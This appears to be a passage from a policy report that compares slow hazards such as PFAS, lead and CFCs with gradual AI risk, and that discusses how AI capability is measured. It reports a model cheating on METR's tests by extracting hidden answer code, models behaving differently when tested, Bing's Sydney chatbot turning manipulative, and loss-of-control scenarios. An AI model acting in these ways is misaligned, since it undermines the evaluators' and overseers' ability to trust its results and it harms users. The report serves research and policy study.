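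PFAS are a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals used in non-stick pans, firefighting foam and waterproof clothing. Many of them barely break down in nature. The American company 3M was the main producer of PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS, and announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical. The European Union restricted PFOS in 2006, and a global treaty did so in 2009. If the warning dates from about 2000, the lag was short, which fits the pattern of quicker responses where there are few producers and available substitutes. But 3M had known since the 1970s that such chemicals were in its workers' blood, so the lag is decades longer if unpublished company evidence counts as a warning.

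Many of the replacements were other PFAS, which regulators then had to examine one by one. The same thing happened when HFCs replaced CFCs. If a substitute has the same fault as the original, the phase-out lag for one chemical can be short while the hazard keeps growing.

Antibiotic resistance has almost none of the conditions that help societies respond quickly. Each time someone takes an antibiotic, bacteria that survive it gain an advantage, so the drugs gradually stop working for everyone. Most of the harm falls on people other than the patient who benefits from the prescription. Millions of doctors and farmers contribute, bacteria cross borders, and new antibiotics are hard to find. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945. The World Health Organization now says that it "threatens the achievements of modern medicine" (quoted in Olson).

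Governments have done most to restrict the use of antibiotics that was easiest to give up. Farmers fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, and better hygiene could achieve much of the same effect. Sweden ended the practice in 1986 and the European Union in 2006, 61 years after Fleming warned about resistance. Similarly, CFCs were phased out first in spray cans, where they were easier to replace.

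### False alarms

The warnings discussed so far all proved correct. If most early warnings were mistaken, a government that acted on them quickly would do a lot of damage. To look for such mistakes, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 hazards that critics had described as false alarms, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume. They counted a hazard as a false alarm only if a government had regulated it and scientists afterwards had at least "high confidence" that it did not pose the suspected risk.

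| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include acid rain, ozone loss, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so critics had at some point called a version of four of the five hazards a false alarm. The four genuine false alarms led to a mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States, a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn against a crop disease.

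The figure of 4 in 88 is weak evidence of how often early warnings in general are wrong, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints about regulation. The 11 unregulated alarms, such as the claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, still count as warnings, and some were false. Olson misreads the study as a review of 88 slow problems in which all but four were failures to act.

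Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers classified risks as "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. Under such criteria, false alarms could be counted as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but maintain that genuine false alarms are few.

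Later evidence has made some of the 32 undecided cases look more hazardous and others less. One of the undecided cases was the health effects of Teflon. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a PFAS that manufacturers used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans, though this does not show that the pans themselves are dangerous. Research on another undecided case, mobile phones and brain cancer, has become more reassuring.

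Swine flu in 1976 met nearly every condition for a quick response. In January a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, so people feared for themselves. The government had a public health agency, a vaccine and an expert committee. Vaccination was expected to cost $135 million, far less than the $3.9 billion that the 1968 pandemic had cost the country. Within two months of the outbreak, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone.

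Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and a rare nerve disease had been reported among them. The pandemic never came. Two studies, one on volunteers and one on monkeys, had suggested that the virus was mild, and one adviser had proposed storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer. Ready institutions, public fear and a cheap remedy help a government act quickly whether the warning is right or wrong.

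Hansen and Tickner reply that mistaken precautions usually do less damage and end sooner than neglected hazards. The swine flu programme lasted less than a year, and regulators eventually dropped the saccharin label. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison with lead, which stayed in American gasoline for about 70 years, supports their claim.

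## Why do some researchers see gradual AI progress as a slow hazard?

Most early writing on AI catastrophe described a sudden event, such as a machine becoming far more capable than people and overwhelming them before they can react. In recent years some researchers have argued that AI could do comparable damage through many modest steps, none of which would alarm anyone. Others reply that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, or that it will advance too quickly for a comparison with slow hazards to help.

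### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the usual account, which she calls decisive, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. In what she calls the accumulative account, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to cope with shocks, until an event that a stronger society could have survived causes a collapse.

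She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. In her account, fragility accumulates, and it can't be measured in tonnes as emissions can.

Her scenario takes place in 2040, after several familiar problems have worsened at the same time. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power and telephone networks. Democratic governments watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian ones do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then attackers use AI to knock out power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate,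 and regional conflicts grow into wars.

An attack on that scale would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario depends on the claim that a healthy society would recover and a weakened one would not. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a disruption can travel, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

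She also answers the objection that so many interacting harms would be impossible to predict. She sees this as a reason to monitor them together, and calls for computer simulations of how they interact. The scenario describes how a collapse could happen, but researchers would need to test such simulations before they could estimate how likely one is.

### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that needs no attacker and no triggering event. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state run without them.

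In the United States, about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages, so companies earn money by making what people want. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would lose the income that gives them influence over what companies make.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue by taxing wages. A policy that lowers wages by a tenth costs it 8 units. If taxes on AI companies come to supply 80 units and wages only 20, the same policy costs 2, so the government has less financial reason to protect wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders,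 and a government that automated their work would no longer face that check.

Ideologies that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear, because they needed living people to spread them. AI systems that can write and spread ideas by themselves would remove that limit on harmful culture.

All of this could happen without an AI system seeking power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Many people already like AI companions because they are patient and always available. Workers and employers have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

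The obvious remedies can move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but decide less and less. The economy looks healthy throughout, so the usual statistics don't show the loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

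Becoming less needed may not make people powerless. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its institutions were strong before it found any. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes although employers no longer need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norwegians still staff their army and civil service, and that today's workers protect pensions because they expect to grow old. No government has yet been able to do without its people altogether, so past cases can't settle the matter.

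### What happens to one user over many conversations

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies the idea on a much smaller scale, to people who use a chatbot every day. Its hypothetical example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the assistant confirms the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider any other.

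A developer that checks answers one at a time would find nothing wrong and miss harms that depend on a history of use. Li and colleagues call it trajectory neglect when safety work underestimates these harms because single incidents are easier to notice and count. Similarly, doctors could not have discovered the link between smoking and lung cancer by examining the effect of one cigarette.

Their evidence comes from studies of social media. In one, people who got approval for expressing moral outrage expressed it more often afterwards. In another, social media use was linked to better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others, and had little or no link to mood in the rest. An average over all of them would have hidden the link to worse moods. Li and colleagues think a chatbot might have a stronger effect than a feed. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot can write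 a reply to the user's latest objection and may remember what the user said last week.

They present this as a hypothesis and say that repeated use isn't harmful in itself. Studies have found that people feel less lonely just after using AI companions. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. The comparison is therefore a better reason to study users over months than to predict what those studies will find.

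### Does gradual progress give people time to correct mistakes?

Many AI safety researchers regard gradual progress as good news, and they usually cite Paul Christiano. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that AI would probably transform the economy over years, with weaker systems having large effects before the most powerful ones arrived. If so, a dangerous fault should first appear in a system too weak to do much damage. Engineers could study the fault, governments could write rules, and the lessons should still apply to the next system because it would be only a little more capable. After a sudden jump, the first serious failure might come from a system that nobody could stop.

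This kind of learning has happened before. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators responded with new limits such as automatic trading halts. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile and manipulative in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. The failure did little harm, and companies learned to prevent it in their products.

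The opposing argument is that people can correct a fault only if they recognise it and can still fix it, and slow progress can make both less likely. People compare each new system with the one they accepted last year, so it seems normal. Meanwhile, companies reorganise around AI and let go of the staff who could have done the work without it. By the time somebody raises the alarm, going back may cost more than anyone will pay. Boin and colleagues observed of creeping crises that officials often lose interest in the cause of an incident once they have dealt with it, so fixing visible failures can make matters worse.

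The Sydney episode also supports this side. Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually modify their public models to prevent such behaviour, but that other companies' models show it after a few lines of prompting. News stories and social media posts about Sydney had become part of the text that developers use to train new models. Prompting could still bring out the underlying pattern after companies had removed the behaviour from their products.

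In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at reaching measurable goals, such as lower reported crime, at the expense of goals that people can't measure.

Part of this dispute is about how fast "gradual" progress is. Suppose a fault does little damage in systems that can complete a day's work on their own, but serious damage in systems that can complete a month's work, or about 20 working days. Task length has to double a little over four times to get from one to the other. If it doubles every year, people have more than four years to fix the fault, about as long as the United States took to ban CFC sprays, which was the fastest response among the five historical hazards. If it doubles every four months, progress is still gradual, but they have only about 17 months.

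The two sides also tend to have different failures in mind. Early, visible failures, such as a chatbot threatening its users, are useful warnings when the later danger is a larger version of the same thing, but less useful when the slow harm is of another kind. The Bayway deaths of 1924, for example, did little to alert people to the slow harm from car exhaust.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much less weight on how fast AI improves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, and that its use in important matters will spread over decades. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

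Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

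Caution explains much of this delay. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a sign that somebody already suspected an infection. Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used AI that generates text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

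Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow, large-scale harms, including inequality, job losses in some occupations, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance. They say their concern roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, with two differences. Her account relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about companies and governments using AI for ordinary purposes. They also think the harms will be extremely serious but probably not existential. They propose building resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks, for example by supporting the press, setting up early warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people predicted had not happened.

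*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and soon far surpass people. The team argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. In one survey, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and in another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The most important early users in their scenario are the AI companies, which face few rules and can use each model to build the next. The team accepts that progress will be continuous, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

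They also reject waiting for more certainty. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. Delay does harm in slower crises too, they write, and many people now wish that governments had built more nuclear power stations decades ago, or that doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that gradual effects at first do not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

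Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as laws and the habits of organisations. The adoption surveys don't settle this, because they count a doctor who has consulted a chatbot once the same as one who consults it about every patient.

But the surveys do show that doctors began using chatbots on their own, mostly without any decision by the hospital. When a hospital buys a sepsis tool, managers meet, pay a supplier and train the staff, and somebody can object at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor count on the long path from invention to use to give people many chances to intervene, but informal use skips several of them.

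Slow spread also doesn't protect people by itself. Cigarette smoking in the United States took six decades to peak, and governments made little use of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow with social media, where it is very hard to prove which harms the product caused. They would reply that this is why governments should prepare early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

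### Which of these harms accumulate?

Loss of control over an AI system, meaning that the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is mostly a sudden hazard. Near misses do not add up to a loss of control. But the damage such a system could do can build up as companies give AI access to more bank accounts, power stations and weapons. The ozone hole was also a sudden loss after a slow build-up.

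Job losses accumulate only in part, because people who lose a job may find another, as most eventually did in past waves of automation. The lasting loss is in skills, if workers get out of practice and young people no longer learn the trade. A government that watched only wages could also be falsely reassured for years. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete.

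Loss of judgement could accumulate as Li and colleagues describe, but nobody has yet shown that it does so on a large scale. It may also be reversible in adults, who could go back to thinking problems through for themselves. Someone who has relied on an AI assistant since childhood would have no earlier habit to go back to. The loss would also be harder to notice because, as with Kehoe's lead measurements, there would be no baseline for comparison.

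Loss of human influence best fits the definition of a slow hazard, if the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is real. Each transfer of work or authority to AI would be small and sensible, but would slightly weaken the people who might later want to reverse it. Carbon dioxide does not weaken governments' ability to cut emissions in this way. So far the case rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on the example of rentier states, which have depended less on their citizens' taxes but have always needed people to run them.

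## How does AI differ from a pollutant?

Power companies don't want the carbon dioxide they emit, but AI developers set out to build capability. American power stations could burn low-sulphur coal or wash the sulphur out of their exhaust and still supply the same electricity. AI developers can't remove the danger as cleanly, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that engineers can repair them can also find them for a thief. Lead additives, CFCs and cigarettes were products too, but in the case of lead, drivers only wanted an engine that didn't knock, and other substances could do that. Some AI harms are closer to by-products. For example, a developer can make a chatbot flatter its users less and keep it useful.

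A timely response to AI is harder because the capability that creates the hazard is also the product. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a longtime climate campaigner points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI companies promise benefits on that scale, which makes the case for restraint harder than any the climate movement had to make. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since fossil fuels also heated homes and moved goods. But economists could estimate the cost of replacing coal, whereas nobody can estimate the cost of forgoing a medical discovery that AI hasn't made yet.

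### Capability has no agreed unit

CFC-11 output can be measured in tonnes and added up across factories. The Montreal Protocol relied on this when it required countries to halve production. A government can't order companies to halve AI capability, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

For years researchers could not draw a long trend line for AI progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon mastered each new test and researchers replaced it with a harder one whose scores weren't comparable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got around this by measuring how long tasks take human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured this way, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%.

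Task length in hours is a less uniform measure of AI progress than tonnes are of a pollutant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

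The measurements are also noisy. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A regulator could therefore rely on the finding that models are improving fast, but not on a rule that takes effect at a horizon of exactly 20 hours.

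In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

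Computing power is easier to add up, but a regulator that tracked only it would have missed a recent acceleration in progress inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR also examined that progress and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A pollutant doesn't react to being measured. The Chinese factories that made CFC-11 illegally could hide their paperwork, but scientists still detected the gas downwind. An AI model may behave differently when it can tell that somebody is testing it, so a good test result is weaker evidence than a clean air sample.

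### Forecasts instead of victims

Doll and Hill began with thousands of recorded lung cancer deaths. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened yet, which makes them harder to respond to. Governments can act on a forecast, as the United States did when it banned CFC spray cans, but that forecast rested on known chemistry and the ban cost little.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) judged that forecasts of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour that made scenarios of nuclear war useful to policymakers. He also doubted that the public would ever fear AI as it fears nuclear weapons, because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People do worry about harms they can picture. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people were concerned about job losses and 27 percent about AI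 systems going rogue.

### Copies that never decay

When factories stop making a long-lived gas, the stock in the air eventually shrinks. But once people outside the developer have copies of a model's weights, the file of numbers it learned in training, no natural process removes those copies. In the tank equation their lifetime is infinite, and the stock can grow even after the developer stops producing anything, because anyone with a copy can make another.

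Vermeer found the same difficulty with other things that governments can't physically lock up. Leaks of nuclear secrets were irreversible, and American export limits on encryption did not stop determined users from getting it. He advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the spread of software or weights.

A stored model, however, does nothing until someone runs it on a suitable computer, whereas CFCs destroy ozone without further human action. Governments can control specialised hardware more easily than files, though Vermeer notes that hardware controls would fail if people could create dangerous models on ordinary machines. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also withdraw a model within a day, faster than any of the five pollutants could clear. A model is therefore easier to recall than a pollutant until its weights leave the company,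 and much harder afterwards.

### Gradual gains and sudden danger

Pollutants have thresholds too, as the acidified lakes and the Antarctic ozone hole showed. With AI, small gains in reliability could bring a similarly sudden change. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model with a 95 percent chance of getting each step right would complete the attack 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it would succeed 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it would succeed 90 percent of the time. Someone who tested only single steps would see a modest improvement, while the attack went from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

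Feedback can also create a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission as an example. If 1,000 neutrons each produce 0.99 new ones on average, there are probably none left after 1,000 generations, but if each produces 1.01, there are about 21 million, even though the reaction itself hardly differs. AI might cross a similar threshold when models do enough of the work of building their successors that each one arrives sooner than the last.

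The page also compares people with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but similar in structure, and they grew gradually, yet only people reached the Moon. The comparison is weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it looks. Others argue that larger brains only let people pass on what they learned, and that building a spacecraft then took many thousands of years of accumulated culture. If Anyone Builds It concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are.

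Some policy researchers want to prepare for thresholds by agreeing in advance on "tripwires", capabilities that would trigger strict and possibly costly safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, proposed a way to choose them. It noted that most attempts so far had come from AI companies, which explained little about their choices. Scientists could work out critical loads for acid rain from the chemistry of soil and water, but AI has no equivalent.

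Anthropic promised extra security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, but it is hard to measure whether that has happened. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by METR's best estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed only about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. That range is too wide to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

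Climate scientists have argued over thresholds for two decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that the term covers very different things. Losing an ice sheet, for example, is irreversible but not abrupt by human standards. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north at between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. In some climate models, the current collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions, so there may be no exact threshold. The same may be true of AI, since a model can fail at a dangerous task on one attempt and succeed on the next.

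Kopp and colleagues also doubt that warnings about tipping points lead to action, because people respond best to threats that seem certain and close. The campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that many people came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain that the fight wasn't lost. Arguments about when AI will match human intelligence could have the same effect. Warning about thresholds is therefore a poor way to persuade people to act early, even though thresholds make waiting more dangerous.

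### Thirteen years and 39 doublings

Newsroom America reports that AI time horizons double every four months. At that rate, they would double 39 times in 13 years, the time between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and a one-hour horizon would grow to 63 million years. This calculation only illustrates the mismatch in pace between the technology and the fastest global agreement among the five hazards, and is not a forecast.

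Current estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months. METR's original estimate, which covered models back to 2019, was about seven months, and its January 2026 update gave 89 days for models released since 2024.

| Past response | Years after the warning | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ban on CFC sprays | 4 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
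| Montreal Protocol | 13 | 22 | 39 | 53 |
| American acid rain law | 23 | 39 | 69 | 94 |
| American limit on lead in gasoline | 48 | 82 | 144 | 197 |

Even the quickest response and the slowest doubling time would allow more than a hundredfold increase. The older hazards grew far more slowly. American cigarette consumption per person doubled about once a decade between 1900 and 1963, and fossil carbon dioxide emissions have not quite doubled in the 47 years since the Charney report.

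The mismatch would be smaller if time horizons overstate progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do, because METR's tasks have clear answers and real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data from June to October 2026, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed doesn't refute his argument, because it rests largely on tasks that are easy to measure. Neither side has shown how danger changes as horizons lengthen. A government needs to know how many doublings separate the first serious warning from severe damage, and nobody knows that number.

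### Differences that help

Feedback on AI comes much faster than it did on tobacco. For example, users discovered within days that Microsoft's Sydney chatbot could be hostile. Developers can also change a model and test the new version almost immediately. This speed helps with visible faults but does little for harms such as lost skills, which would take years to appear however quickly the software changes.

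AI also leaves better records than leaded gasoline did, because AI companies can store every test score, training run and conversation. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff and estimated the speed-up and its causes. However, Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. The records allow a quick investigation only if the company gives investigators access to them.

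The third advantage, and the one that differs most from the tobacco case, is that some developers acknowledge the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Regulators don't have to spend decades convincing companies of a risk they already acknowledge.

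People who admit a risk don't always act on it. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that many developers apparently believe their work could threaten humanity, yet companies keep releasing stronger systems faster. It attributes this to the shift of power from governments to companies, governments' fear of driving innovation abroad, and the same failures of global cooperation that have held back climate policy. Similarly, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs but did so only after governments had made a treaty.

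### Nuclear weapons, the internet, encryption and genes

Pollution may not be the best comparison for AI. Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, looks instead at four technologies that governments and scientists have tried to control since 1945.

| Technology | What control relied on | What happened | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Tracking fissile material, tests and missiles | Ten countries have acquired them, while President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 would by the 1970s | AI's end products are files, and commercial uses have driven its development |
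| Internet | Open standards that engineers agreed among themselves | It spread worldwide, but governments sometimes struggled to protect their own interests | Its early developers foresaw few risks to human safety |
| Encryption | American export limits | Determined users got it anyway, and weakened versions left security holes that were still turning up in 2023 | The security risks were probably smaller |
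| Genetic engineering | A voluntary pause, then safety rules | Laboratories observed the pause of the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created gene-edited babies | Researchers broadly agreed on the risks, and the work involves living cells |

Vermeer thinks the right way to govern AI depends on how it develops. If dangerous systems need scarce hardware, something like the international inspection of nuclear material might work. If almost anyone can build them, he prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. The 1970s pause in genetic engineering research worked because a fairly small group of scientists shared a view of the danger. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

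These comparisons are better guides than pollution to the problem of copied files, but they are less useful for understanding harm that builds up unnoticed. The exception is the internet, whose history Vermeer finds fits a pattern the scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, when nobody can see its effects, and hard to change once the effects are clear. Lead in gasoline followed the same pattern.

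People who work on climate policy still see many similarities between AI and climate change. An energy researcher writing in Resources, an environmental policy magazine, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its risks are global, may be irreversible, and include a small chance of catastrophe that justifies precautions. The main difference is that the feared disasters could come within years instead of decades. This leaves less time, but it could also make a response easier, because precautions would protect the voters who pay for them.

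The campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* thinks AI may be more tractable than climate change because it has a handful of leading developers instead of billions of emitters. But AI researchers have nothing comparable to the consensus that climate scientists spent years building, which reassured policymakers. The essay's most practical warning is against neglecting adaptation. For years climate campaigners treated preparing for warming as surrender, and Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, so money for flood defences and similar measures came late to many of the places that needed it most. The essay quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argue that controlling which AI systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also prepare for the systems they fail to stop.

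## Can harm from AI be measured and traced to its cause?

By the late 1970s a blood test could show how much lead an American had absorbed from all sources, and instruments in Antarctica could measure the ozone layer directly. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers mostly measure capability, which is more like measuring how toxic a chemical is. Capability alone can't show that harm is under way, because even a very toxic chemical harms nobody who isn't exposed to it. Researchers also need to know how much people use AI, what they use it for, and what then happens to their jobs, judgement or safety.

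### How METR builds its time horizon

The best-known gauge of capability is METR's time horizon. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on a set of tasks that skilled people have already completed, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when a task is as long as the horizon. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model should succeed at 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

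The estimates depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

The larger problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). That is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but it also removed the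 only data on several of the longest tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

The time horizon is also probably longest for the kinds of work AI does best. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and testers prefer such work because they can score it. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR tested them on scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to check.

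### Tests that wear out, and models that notice them

Most other tests of AI do not last long. Models solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a set of software engineering tests in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024, according to figures quoted in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more recent example, a test of the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably managed between 15 and 40 minutes this year, but it came so close to the top of the test that the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

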